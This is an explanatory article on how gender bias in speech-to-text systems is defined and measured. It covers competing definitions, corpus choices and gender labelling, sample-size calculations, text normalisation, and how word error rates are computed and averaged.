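# Gender bias in speech-to-text systems: how it is defined, measured and found

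## What counts as gender bias in speech recognition

Automatic speech recognition (ASR), or speech-to-text, is software that turns recorded speech into written text. It is used for automatic captions on videos and calls, in dictation programs, and in phones and household devices that take spoken commands. Every ASR system gets some words wrong, and the share it gets wrong varies from speaker to speaker. Gender bias, in the loosest sense, is a difference in that share between women and men, or between either of them and people who are neither. Researchers have looked for it for two decades, with conflicting results. Some found more errors on women's speech, some found more on men's, and some found no difference. The results conflict partly because researchers chose different speakers and systems, and partly because they use the word "bias" for different things.

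### From audio to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe speech recognition as mapping a sound wave to the right string of words. The software usually first cuts the wave into short overlapping slices, commonly 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each slice at different frequencies. A word in ordinary English conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or about 25 slices. The recogniser has to turn this long sequence of measurements into a much shorter sequence of letters.

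Older speech recognition systems split the task between separate models. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) used a system of this kind in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*. Its acoustic model, the only part trained on voices, learned from about 100 hours of French radio and television to estimate which speech sounds each stretch of audio contained. A pronunciation model linked those sounds to a vocabulary of 80,000 words, and a language model, built from more than three billion words of text, scored how plausible each sequence of words was.

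End-to-end networks combine these parts into a single model that learns from recordings paired with transcripts how to turn audio into text. OpenAI's Whisper, which several gender studies have tested, has an encoder that turns the audio into an internal representation and a decoder that writes the text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the audio and the text already written. Its second version learned from 680,000 hours of speech. Other end-to-end networks assign letters to the slices of audio more directly; Jurafsky and Martin rate them as less accurate but easier to adapt to live transcription. Errors are harder to study in end-to-end networks because an engineer can't test the acoustic model separately from the language model, as is possible in older systems.

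Many recent recognisers use a large language model (LLM), a network already trained to predict text on enormous text collections, to write the transcript. *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a speech encoder processes the audio, a network called a projector converts the encoder's output into input that the LLM can take, and the LLM generates the words one after another. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) gives Qwen3-ASR as an example of a dedicated recogniser that pairs a speech encoder with an LLM, and Gemini as a general-purpose model that also accepts speech. Systems that use LLMs now do very well on standard tests. In March 2026, an LLM was the decoder in at least six of the top ten systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which ranks open and commercial systems on English recordings. The studies whose definitions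 of bias appear below all tested older or end-to-end systems.

### How voices vary with gender

A recogniser normally receives audio without a label for the speaker's gender, but gender can still affect the results. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, that a model can often recover traits such as gender from the voice.

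Some of the difference between men's and women's voices is anatomical. Men's vocal folds vibrate more slowly on average, which gives their voices a lower pitch, or fundamental frequency. Men's vocal tracts, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, are also longer on average, so they resonate at lower frequencies. These resonances distinguish one vowel from another, so the recogniser receives different patterns of energy when a man and a woman say the same vowel.

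The rest of the difference between men's and women's voices is learned. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) reviews research, some of it with transgender speakers, on how social habits influence which part of their pitch range people use and how they pronounce vowels and s-like consonants. The gap between men's and women's pitch also differs between Japanese and English speakers, which is hard to explain by anatomy alone.

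These are all differences between averages, and the groups overlap heavily. A low-voiced woman can share a pitch with a high-voiced man, and no habit of speech belongs to only one gender. A difference in voice also doesn't have to produce a difference in errors. Attanasio and colleagues measured pitch, intensity and speaking rate in their test recordings and found that men and women usually differed, but that these differences rarely tracked the difference in error rates.

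### The definition of Garnerin and colleagues

*Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021) defines gender bias as "a systematically and statistically worse recognition for a gender category". This is the definition closest to how recognisers are tested in practice, but nearly all its terms are open to interpretation.

One study of audiobooks measured bias using the word error rate (WER), which divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the length of a correct human-made transcript. It computed one rate for each audiobook in its test set and compared 49 books read by women with 38 read by men. Only 40 people read those 87 books, so some readers counted more than once. In an earlier study of French broadcasts, the same researchers computed a rate for each speaker in each episode. Both methods are defensible, but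 they can give different results from the same transcripts. WER also treats all words alike, so a missed "the" counts as much as a missed surname. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers generally agree that content words such as "Tuesday" should count for more, but have not settled on a measure that works for every use.

Garnerin and colleagues use "statistically" to mean that the difference passes a significance test. They ran the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the rates for women and men came from the same distribution. They counted a gap as significant when that probability was below 1 in 100. A gap that passes is unlikely to be due to luck, but it may still be small, because even a trivial difference will pass with enough recordings. A serious difference can also fail if there are too few recordings.

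"Systematically" is harder to interpret, and their procedure is a better guide to its meaning than their text. They retrained their recogniser with different random starting values, and then with different selections of readers, to see how much the results changed. Two of the training sets had equal numbers of books by women and by men, but different readers. Women's error rate was higher with both sets, but the gap exceeded the 1 per cent threshold with only one. So only one of the two models meets the definition as it stands, although they built both the same way.

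How widely a gap must persist therefore depends on the claim. A claim about a finished product, such as a captioning service, concerns one trained model, so the gap must persist with new speakers and new recordings. A claim about a way of building recognisers is broader, and the gap must also persist after retraining.

The "gender category" in the 2021 definition is not limited to female and male, and the definition does not specify that women fare worse, but most of the evidence covers only two categories. The audiobook corpus (a corpus is a collection of recordings with transcripts) labels every reader as female or male. Garnerin and colleagues call this binary reductive, but kept to it because they had no data on non-binary speakers and thought an audit for them would need its own method. They add that two people who share a gender label are not interchangeable in a corpus, which follows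 from the overlap between voices. Attanasio and colleagues had a third label, "Other", in recordings that volunteers contributed to the Common Voice project. They had between 8 (in Catalan) and 86 such recordings for each language they compared, and they present the result as exploratory.

### A gap in one test and bias in a system

A gender gap is any difference in error rate between gender groups in one test, whatever its cause or direction. Gender bias is a systematic gap, meaning one that is larger than chance would explain and not confined to one sample of speakers or one training run. A gap depends on the speakers, recordings and transcripts used in the test as well as on the recogniser, so calling a recogniser biased is a prediction about how it will do with speakers who haven't been tested.

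*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every test result as an estimate of real-life bias that depends on the data used. It cites a study on the Fair-Speech corpus in which men's error rate was twice women's. The men in that corpus were also far more likely to be African American, and recognisers often make more errors on African American English, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to gender. Results on the French broadcasts also varied with the data. Over 70 hours of radio and television, the recogniser did significantly worse on women, but on some individual shows it did better on them.

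Studies of gender bias in speech recognition often disagree, probably in part because the systems they test have different biases. Attanasio and colleagues ran two multilingual recognisers, Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, on the same recordings and found that which gender had the advantage could depend on the model as well as the language. Herron and colleagues reason that if all recognisers share the same biases, conflicting results must come from the studies' methods, but this finding makes that premise doubtful.

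Whether a system is biased can also depend on which components count as part of it. Telephone codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission, degrade women's speech more than men's, according to work cited by Lin and colleagues. A recogniser that does equally well on clean recordings of women and men could still show a gap on phone calls, and this would affect callers whichever component caused it. One of the seven fairness conditions in Lin and colleagues' survey covers this situation by requiring the groups' error rates to stay close together when the same noise or distortion affects everybody's recordings.

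### Bias as a large difference, bias as harm

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, consider a recogniser biased when its accuracy is "much worse for one gender than the other". Unlike the 2021 definition, this one considers the size of the gap, which is useful because a gap of a tenth of a percentage point may be statistically significant and still make no practical difference. But they set no threshold for "much" and ran no significance test. They call a small version of Whisper biased against women because its error rates were 11.69 per cent for women and 9.07 per cent for men, on test recordings by 17 women and 16 men. With so few speakers, a few voices that are unusually hard to recognise could account for much of the gap.

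Attanasio and colleagues instead call a system biased if it risks adding to the harms that fall on minority groups. They measure each group against men, whom they call the socially advantaged group. They consider two kinds of harm, allocative and representational, a distinction that goes back to 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues.

Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of a resource, an opportunity or a service. In speech recognition it mostly means a worse service. People whose dictation contains more errors spend more time correcting it, which Lin and colleagues describe as a functional tax on the group concerned. In medical dictation, where the errors can include wrong drug names and dosages, patients may also be harmed. Archives and search services can use transcripts to make radio and television searchable, and Garnerin and colleagues warn that if a recogniser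 does systematically worse on women, programmes in which women speak will be less well indexed, making women less visible in public debate and in the historical record. They predict this from error rates and did not measure what any search service returned.

Representational harm is damage to how people see a group, for instance when a system's failures reinforce a stereotype. The usual example is from 2011, when drivers were finding that in-car voice systems worked less well for women. An executive in the voice technology business suggested that "women could be taught to speak louder" and to aim their voices at the microphone. The remark blamed women's voices for the problem, and Garnerin and colleagues and Attanasio and colleagues cite it as an example of the idea that women and technology do not go together.

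Inaccurate captions can lower viewers' opinion of a speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 people in the United States short clips of talks, some with accurate subtitles and some with subtitles based on the output of Google Meet, which had got about three words in ten wrong. On a five-point scale, viewers rated the speaker at about 3.9 when the subtitles were accurate and about 3.5 when they were not. They also thought less of the content of the talk. If recognisers make more errors on one gender, its members will presumably be rated lower more often, but this is an inference. All four speakers were men, the researchers varied accent and not gender, and an error rate of three words in ten is far above the gap of two or three percentage points that ElGhazaly and colleagues called bias.

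Differences in error rates between women and men may not match differences in harm. Attanasio and colleagues suppose that a transcript becomes unusable once its error rate passes 20 per cent. By that standard Whisper served Dutch women and men equally well, while in Arabic half of the men's recordings and 40 per cent of the women's fell below it. If the threshold is raised to about 40 per cent, the Arabic difference disappears. The same transcripts can therefore harm one group more than another or treat them alike, depending on what people need the text for. Errors that are acceptable in a search index may make a dictated prescription unusable. Even when error rates are equal, one group may be harmed more because its errors fall on names and numbers, while the other's fall on small words that a reader can fill in.

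### A recogniser that does worse on men

One model built by ElGhazaly and colleagues is a test of the three definitions. They retrained several versions of Whisper on audiobooks, varying the proportion of women among the readers. The version trained only on women had an error rate of 9.51 per cent for men and 7.62 per cent for women.

Under the 2021 definition this could be gender bias, with men as the category that fares worse, but nobody has yet shown that it is. The gap comes from one training run and 16 male readers, and it has not been tested for significance. To find out, a researcher would have to run that test, then repeat the comparison with other speakers and another training run.

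If the criterion is "much worse", whether the model trained on women alone is biased against men is a matter of judgement. Its error rate is about a quarter higher for men than for women. ElGhazaly and colleagues spoke of bias in the original Whisper model, where the error rate was 29 per cent higher for women than for men. They also describe training on women alone as leading to less fairness, so they would probably call this model biased too, though their definition doesn't require it.

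Under the harm-based definition in Attanasio and colleagues' statement, a recogniser that favours women is not biased. Men are the reference group, and such a recogniser does not add to the harms women suffer. Confirming a gap of the same size on thousands of speakers would not change this, although the gap would still fall short of the equal performance they name as the ideal outcome.

Researchers disagree over whether bias means any unequal treatment or only unequal treatment that deepens an existing disadvantage. The main reason for considering disadvantage comes from Lin and colleagues, who argue that a purely technical notion of bias, with no account of who suffers and why it is wrong, tends to reduce bias to a problem of unbalanced data. But a definition that counts only harm to disadvantaged groups fits allocative harm poorly. In the version that Garnerin and colleagues adopted in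 2019, allocative harm occurs whenever a system performs better or worse for a certain group, including men. A man who has to correct a quarter more errors in his dictation gets worse service, whatever position men hold in society. The narrower definition fits representational harm better, because the stereotype that these studies document concerns women's voices.

Attanasio and colleagues first define bias as harm to disadvantaged groups, but by the end of the paper they use the word for a gap in either direction. They conclude that the two recognisers "consistently exhibit gender bias" across 19 languages, and they explain in the next sentence that the gaps favour men in some languages and women in others. Readers therefore have to check the numbers to see which gender a gap favours.

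## Choosing the speakers, gender labels and recordings

Testers mostly reuse existing corpora, so a corpus builder with other purposes in mind has usually decided which speakers count as women and which as men, what those speakers say, and what kind of microphone they use. Some of these choices can hide a gender gap or create one, and a tester who hasn't looked into them may wrongly attribute their effects to the recogniser.

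### Where gender labels come from

The most direct way to label speakers is to ask them. Volunteers for Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read aloud, can state their age, gender and accent or leave the fields blank (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019, *Common Voice*). Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited eight speech corpora in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* and found that speakers had supplied their own gender labels in all eight.

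The drawback is that people may not answer. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the 2.4 million Pashto clips in the December 2025 release of Common Voice have no gender label. A tester who discards those clips tests only the people who chose to answer, and nobody knows whether a recogniser would treat the others differently.

Some corpora take the label from public records instead. *VoxPopuli* consists of speeches in the European Parliament, and Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) collected the speakers' details from the Parliament's website together with the audio. *ParlaSpeech 3.0* (2025) uses similar records for the Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments, and these records also give each speaker's year of birth. Speakers don't have to volunteer any information, but the tester is limited to the categories the parliament uses.

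If nobody asked the speakers their gender and no record of it exists, a listener or a program can guess it from the voice. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, call this perceived gender and want it identified as such in any corpus that uses it. Guessing is especially risky in a bias test because the mistakes aren't random. A listener may mistake a low-voiced woman for a man. If the recogniser does badly on low-voiced women, its errors on her speech then count towards the men's error rate, and the test misses the failure it should find.

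What people talk about can also mislead software about their gender. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) used synthetic voices to test models that take in speech and reply in speech. It found that when the topic went against the stereotype for the speaker's gender, the models relied on the topic over the voice and got most speakers' gender wrong in all three languages tested.

Some researchers combine the methods. For *MedVoiceBias* (2025), a study of medical advice from speech models, three annotators had to agree on the age and gender of 12 Common Voice speakers. This kind of check catches careless labels, but it can exclude people whose voices don't match what listeners expect of their gender.

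### What researchers mean by "gender"

Even a gender label that comes from the speaker is hard to interpret if a paper doesn't define it. Sanchez, Ross and Markl searched papers from Interspeech, an annual conference on speech research, for the words "gender" and "sex". After excluding papers that used the words only to describe a matched sample, they had 107 from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 79 defined neither term and another 16 defined them only in part. In total, 92 papers treated gender as only male or female, 86 did not distinguish gender from sex, and 88 never mentioned perceived gender. Definitions had begun to improve by 2023, but most papers still lacked one. The review covers speech research in general, including 12 papers on software that guesses gender, so it describes the field as a whole more than bias testing in particular.

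Sanchez and colleagues use "sex" for biological attributes and "gender" for a social identity that one can learn only by asking. Self-declared gender labels work well for finding which people a recogniser serves badly, but less well for explaining why, because people of the same gender can differ in the physical traits that affect the voice. Most cisgender men (men whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth) went through the testosterone puberty that tends to lower the voice, but so did some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people. Learned habits of speech may follow gender instead.

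Researchers can easily mix up the terms, as they have with Fleurs, a corpus of sentences read aloud in 102 languages. In *FLEURS*, Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) write of balancing the "sex ratio" of their readers, while Attanasio and colleagues treat the same labels as the speakers' declared gender identity. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) more cautiously treats its labels from Common Voice as groupings taken from the corpus's metadata, which do not fully measure anyone's identity or biology.

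### Speakers who are neither male nor female

Speakers outside the two main gender categories are scarce in every general-purpose corpus that Sheppard and colleagues audited. None of the 94,911 audited speakers in Common Voice's release 22 had chosen "transgender" or "non-binary". The largest share was 1.44 per cent of about 5,567 people, in the second version of Casual Conversations, a set of videos that Meta built for testing fairness. *CASPER* (2025), a newer corpus of spontaneous speech, has 3 non-binary speakers among 208.

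Speech corpora have few trans and non-binary speakers partly because of the options on the form. According to Sanchez and colleagues, contributors to the 2021 release of Common Voice could choose only "female" or "male", and by early 2024 the list also had "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say". But the longer list evidently did not bring in many of these speakers. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* that a non-binary speaker who fills in the form truthfully reveals that they belong to a marginalised group, while a man or woman who isn't trans does not. Voices are also hard to anonymise, so some corpora made with gender-diverse speakers restrict access. One, with 14 speakers, is available only after a meeting with the lead researcher.

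Testers usually drop non-binary speakers or merge them with other groups. Meta's Fair-Speech corpus of spoken commands contains only women and men. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the corpus builders had few recordings from non-binary participants and feared skewed results. The worry is reasonable, because a handful of people is too few for a reliable error rate, but the builders could have released the recordings without calculating one. Without those recordings, nobody else can combine them with recordings from other corpora, and a finding that the recogniser treats "both genders" alike applies only to women and men.

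Herron and colleagues accept merging small groups into "other" when there is no better way to reach a usable number of speakers, and acknowledge that it hides their separate identities. Merging can also hide errors, because a trans woman, a trans man and a non-binary person may have very different voices, and a recogniser that does badly on one and well on the others will get a middling average. Common Voice's current list makes this worse because contributors can pick only one option. A trans woman has to choose between "female" and "transgender", and choosing "transgender" removes her from the women's results. Existing tests of speakers labelled "other" use very little speech. In the first version of Casual Conversations, these speakers account for 0.2 of the 573 hours.

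### Identical text or natural speech

If a woman and a man read the same sentence, any difference in errors must come from their voices, their pronunciation or the recordings, not their choice of words. In the Speech Accent Archive, every speaker reads the same English passage.

Fleurs only approximates a design in which women and men read the same sentences. Conneau and colleagues took 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia, already translated into 101 other languages, and had three native speakers read each one. They aimed for at least 30 per cent of either sex "when possible". Other workers then discarded recordings that did not match the text, and in the first version about 21.5 per cent of the sentences lost all three readings. Many of the remaining sentences probably have readers of only one sex, so a comparison on the same words must use only sentences that both women and men have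 read.

Common Voice is also read speech, but women and men read different sentences in its official test sets because Ardila and colleagues removed repeated sentences. Differences in sentence difficulty should even out over thousands of clips, but they may not in a language with a few hundred test clips.

Natural speech includes differences in vocabulary, sentence length and disfluencies (filled pauses, repetitions and restarts) that fixed text leaves out. Attanasio and colleagues cite studies of Dutch and English conversation that found fewer errors on women's speech and attributed this partly to men's more frequent disfluencies and more informal style. If that is right, a test in which everyone reads the same text would miss a gap that users of a captioning service experience.

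Herron and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of corpus depends on the research question. A corpus in which everyone says comparable things gives a poor estimate of real-world bias if the groups don't speak alike in the real world, but it suits a study of the voice alone. In natural speech, one group may happen to get harder topics. Researchers can check for this before transcribing anything. Herron and colleagues calculated the share of each Fair-Speech speaker's words that were not in a standard English dictionary and found little variation. They also point to a 2020 study of racial disparities that used perplexity, a measure of how difficult a text is for a language model to predict.

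Fair-Speech is a compromise between the two approaches. Veliche and colleagues gave participants broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends, and let them choose their own words. They rejected scripts because people pause differently when reading and stumble over unfamiliar names.

### Recording quality and microphones

Noisy recordings raise the error rate for any speaker. If the men in a corpus used worse microphones than the women, or recorded in noisier rooms, the recogniser will appear to do worse on men. Some corpus builders avoid this by recording everyone in the same way, but Common Voice can't, because its volunteers use whatever device they own. The project also stores the audio as MP3, a compressed format that loses some detail. Conneau and colleagues kept both quiet and noisy recordings in Fleurs.

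Herron and colleagues list Fair-Speech among the corpora with uniform recording conditions, but its participants recorded themselves on phones. The recordings varied enough that the researchers removed any with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, the level at which speech is ten times as powerful as the noise. Removing noisy recordings makes sense when the question is about voices, but less so when people will use the system in kitchens and cars. Herron and colleagues also see value in keeping some noisy audio, because certain groups are more likely to have old equipment or noisy surroundings. Whether or not testers remove noisy recordings, they can compare the noise levels of women's and men's recordings with little effort and no transcripts.

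How a corpus builder selects recordings can also bias the result. To remove faulty transcripts from VoxPopuli, Wang and colleagues ran older recognisers over the parliamentary speeches and discarded segments where the output differed from the official transcript by more than 20 per cent of characters. If those recognisers did worse on women, the filter would have removed more of the difficult recordings of women, and any later test on the corpus would understate the gap. Wang and colleagues do not report how many segments of each gender the filter removed.

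A tester also has to check whether the recogniser was trained on the test recordings. Developers commonly train on LibriSpeech, a large set of English audiobooks, and on Common Voice. Ardila and colleagues put each speaker in only one of Common Voice's training, development and test sets, and Attanasio and colleagues used only the development and test sets to avoid recordings that a recogniser might have been trained on. The terms of use for Fair-Speech and the second version of Casual Conversations forbid training on them.

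### The corpora in common use

The table lists seven corpora that recur in studies of gender gaps. LibriSpeech's readme, which the code-hosting site DagsHub reproduces, mentions a list of each reader's gender and amount of audio without identifying who assigned the gender. LibriSpeech's speaker count comes from *LibriTTS* (2019). The details of Sonos, a corpus of commands to smart speakers, come from *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026). Those of Casual Conversations come from *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), for which Liu, Zhang and colleagues added transcripts to the corpus's first version.

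| Corpus | Kind of speech | Speakers | Source of gender label | Other traits recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks, English | 2,484 | List of readers, origin unexplained | None |
| Common Voice | Sentences read by volunteers, many languages | 94,911 (release 22, as audited) | Self-declared, optional | Age, accent |
| Fleurs | Wikipedia sentences read aloud, 102 languages | Not identified | Self-declared | None |
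| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches, 16 languages with transcripts | 4,295 | Parliament's website | None |
| Fair-Speech | Prompted voice commands, US | 593 | Self-declared | Age, ethnicity, income, first language |
| Sonos | Smart-speaker commands | 1,038 | Corpus metadata, two classes | Age, dialect; ethnicity for some |
| Casual Conversations (first version) | Unscripted talk on video, US | 3,011 | Self-declared | Age, skin tone as judged by annotators |

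Only the last three record enough about the speakers for a tester to check whether some other difference explains an apparent gender gap. Even in these, the groups are unbalanced, which is the source of the dispute over Fair-Speech. Fleurs has no speaker identities, so Attanasio and colleagues used software to group its recordings by voice and estimate who was speaking. In VoxPopuli, women make up 29.6 per cent of the English speakers and 23.7 per cent of the Polish ones. Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 20 speakers for each language's test set, and a set of that size could easily contain only five or six women.

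### How many speakers a test needs

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the smallest number of speakers, n, in each group:

n > 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap that the tester wants to detect, and σ, the standard deviation of error rates within a group, measures how much individual speakers differ. The value z_α sets how often chance alone will produce a "significant" gap in either direction. At 1.96, this happens in one test out of 20. The value z_β sets how likely the test is to detect a real gap of size δ, and 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance.

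If a tester repeatedly drew new groups of n women and n men, the difference between their average error rates would have a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A real gap can be detected reliably only if it is at least z_α + z_β times that standard deviation. Solving for n gives the formula.

With a gap of 10 percentage points (δ = 0.10) and a standard deviation of 15 points (σ = 0.15), the required sample size is 2 × 2.80² × 0.0225 / 0.01, or about 35 speakers per group. Herron and colleagues describe their test as one-sided, meaning that it can detect a gap in only one direction, but their figure of 35 uses the two-sided value, z_α = 1.96. The one-sided value, 1.645, gives 28 speakers per group. The two-sided figure is safer because published gaps run in both directions.

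Ten points is a very large gap. ElGhazaly and colleagues described a difference of 2.6 points as bias. Because the formula squares δ, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 25 times as many speakers as detecting one of 10 points, or about 880 women and 880 men. Neither Fair-Speech, with 321 women and 272 men, nor the whole Sonos corpus, with 1,038 speakers, is that large.

These numbers depend heavily on σ. Herron and colleagues considered 15 points reasonable for Fair-Speech, where some speakers had average error rates above 100 per cent. Because only the ratio of σ to δ matters, 35 speakers per group are again enough to detect a gap of 2 points if σ is just 3 points. A tester should therefore estimate σ from a small trial with the same recogniser before deciding how many speakers to recruit. The formula also gives the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect. With 16 speakers per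 group, about as many as ElGhazaly and colleagues had, that gap is about as large as σ. They could count on detecting their gap only if σ was no more than about 2.6 points.

Individual speakers can differ far more than that, even in a group that looks uniform. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features*, took five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded with neck microphones in a quiet room. They transcribed the recordings with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to keep disfluencies in the text. Error rates averaged 9.88 per cent and ranged from 3.06 to 32.39 per cent, with nine of the men between 6 and 8.5 per cent.

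These figures give a standard deviation of roughly 7 points, so detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 190 speakers per group. Most of that variation comes from one man, without whom the standard deviation would be about 3 points and the average error rate about 8 per cent. He alone raised the average by nearly 2 points, which is as large as many of the gender gaps that researchers report.

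No single speech habit explained the spread in errors. The man with the most disfluencies had a roughly average number of errors, because most of his disfluencies were filled pauses, and the recogniser got 93 per cent of those right. The men with the best and worst transcripts both spoke quickly, but the first spoke very clearly, while the second slurred his sounds and often broke off in the middle of words. Matching women and men on speaking rate, for example, would not have made these speakers comparable.

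Recording each speaker for longer makes up for a shortage of speakers only up to a point. A short recording gives a rough estimate of a person's error rate, which adds to the measured variation between speakers. Herron and colleagues write the measured spread as σ + ε, where ε shrinks as each speaker contributes more words. But σ stays the same however long people talk, because it reflects real differences between them. A hundred hours of recordings from five women would give almost exact error rates for those five, but little information about women in general.

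Counting each recording as a separate observation makes the problem worse, because a system tends to do similarly well or badly on recordings of the same person. A test on thousands of clips from a few dozen people can then produce a highly significant result that depends on only those few dozen voices. A large speaker count can also mislead if a few people made most of the recordings. The Pashto part of Common Voice has 6,654 speakers, but Jahani and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for their contributions, on a scale where 0 means that everyone recorded the same number of clips and 1 means that one person recorded them all.

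A corpus needs more speakers as they are divided into more groups. Fair-Speech sorts people into two genders, four age bands and seven ethnic groups, which makes 56 combinations. Detecting a gap of even 10 points takes 35 speakers per combination, or 1,960 people, more than three times as many as Fair-Speech has. In the second version of Casual Conversations, the 1.44 per cent of speakers outside the two main gender categories come to about 80 people. They are divided among trans men, trans women and non-binary speakers, so at least one of those groups must have fewer than 35.

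## Computing the error rate of each gender group

For each recording, the tester has a reference transcript and the recogniser's output. To compute one error rate for women and one for men, the tester normalises the texts, aligns them, counts the errors and averages over each group. The choice of average matters most in a gender test, because the same transcripts can give women the lower error rate under one average and men the lower rate under another.

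### Normalising the texts

The output can differ from the reference even when the recogniser got every word right. One text may have "7" where the other has "seven", or American spelling where the other has British. Normalisation rewrites both texts in a common form so that these differences don't count as errors. Testers usually put everything in lower case, remove punctuation, and make number formats and spelling consistent.

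These steps change the score a great deal. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), the average WER for the same transcripts was 21.83 per cent on raw text, 11.29 per cent without capitals and punctuation, and 10.16 per cent after further replacements, mostly of spellings and number formats.

Many testers use the normaliser that OpenAI published with Whisper. For English, it expands contractions, converts British spellings to American ones and writes numbers as digits. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that for other languages it does little more than remove capitals and punctuation. They compared two correct transcripts of the same Polish parliamentary speeches, one with numbers in words and one with numbers in digits, and got a WER of more than 2 per cent between them.

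Attanasio and colleagues applied OpenAI's normaliser to Whisper's output, so their Whisper results for every language except English probably count some differences in number format as errors. These raise the error rates of both genders, but distort the gap between them only if one gender's recordings contain more numbers. That is unlikely in Fleurs, where women and men read from the same set of sentences, but more likely in VoxPopuli, where politicians choose their own words and some talk about budgets.

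A normaliser can also favour one recogniser over another. Whisper's developers acknowledge in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) that they wrote their normaliser alongside the model and may have fitted it to the way Whisper transcribes speech. When they compared it with an independent normaliser, the two gave similar results on most test corpora, but theirs lowered Whisper's error rate significantly more on three.

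### Scoring one sentence by hand

Suppose a woman says "I am not free until seven on Tuesday" and the recogniser writes "I'm free until 7 on a Thursday." After full normalisation, a scoring program lines up the two texts word by word:

| Reference | i | am | not | free | until | 7 | on | – | tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | i | am | – | free | until | 7 | on | a | thursday |
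| **Error** | | | deletion | | | | | insertion | substitution |

The program looks for the alignment with the fewest errors, and that smallest number is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. It works up from shorter pieces. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of errors between the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the output. Then

d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

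where c is 0 if word i of the reference matches word j of the output, and 1 if it doesn't. The three options stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The program starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, and the value for the two complete texts is the number of errors. Sometimes several alignments tie. Here "tuesday" could equally be paired with "a", which would make "thursday" the insertion, but the total would still be three.

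With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 37.5 per cent.

If the tester doesn't convert numbers, "seven" against "7" counts as a fourth error, and the WER for the same recogniser output rises to 50 per cent. If the tester doesn't expand contractions either, "I'm" against "I am" adds a substitution and a deletion, and the WER rises to 75 per cent.

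Normalisers also introduce errors. Kacprzak and Fraś give the example of "It's twelve twenty-five", which a recogniser correctly writes as "It's 12:25". OpenAI's English normaliser turns the reference into "it is 1225" and the output into "it is 12 25", so a correct transcript is scored as having two errors in three words. This hardly affects the error rate of a long recording, but many recordings in a corpus of voice commands are about this short.

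WER can exceed 100 per cent because inserted words add to the errors but not to N. This explains how some Fair-Speech speakers could have average error rates above 100 per cent.

### Three ways to average

Testers can combine recordings into a group's score in three ways. If E is a number of errors and N a number of reference words, then for a group with n speakers and U recordings, or utterances:

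- Pooled WER = Σ E / Σ N, with both sums over the whole group
- Utterance-averaged WER = (1/U) Σ (E_u / N_u), summed over recordings u
- Speaker-averaged WER = (1/n) Σ (E_s / N_s), summed over speakers s

Take a test with two women and two men.

| Speaker | Words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Woman B | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Man C | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Man D | 500 | 60 | 12% |

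The women's pooled WER is 7.5 per cent (75 errors in 1,000 words) and the men's is 11 per cent (110 in 1,000), so by this measure the recogniser does better on women. The women's speaker-averaged WER is 17.5 per cent, the mean of 5 and 30 per cent, while the men's is still 11 per cent, so by this measure the recogniser does worse on women. The results differ because Woman A supplied nine-tenths of the women's words, which gives her nine-tenths of the weight in their pooled score but only half in their speaker average.

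The utterance average depends on how the audio is divided into recordings. Suppose every recording has 100 words and each speaker's errors are spread evenly. The women then have ten recordings, nine of them by woman A, and an average error rate of 7.5 per cent. If woman B's 100 words are instead recorded as ten short commands, the women have 19 recordings and their average rises to 18.2 per cent, even though the transcripts are the same.

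Pooled WER gives the share of women's words in the collection that the recogniser got wrong, which is useful to an archive planning to transcribe similar material. The utterance average gives the error rate of a typical recording, and suits a product that handles one command at a time. The speaker average estimates the error rate that a woman picked at random can expect. It is usually the right average for a claim of gender bias, because such a claim is about women and men as people.

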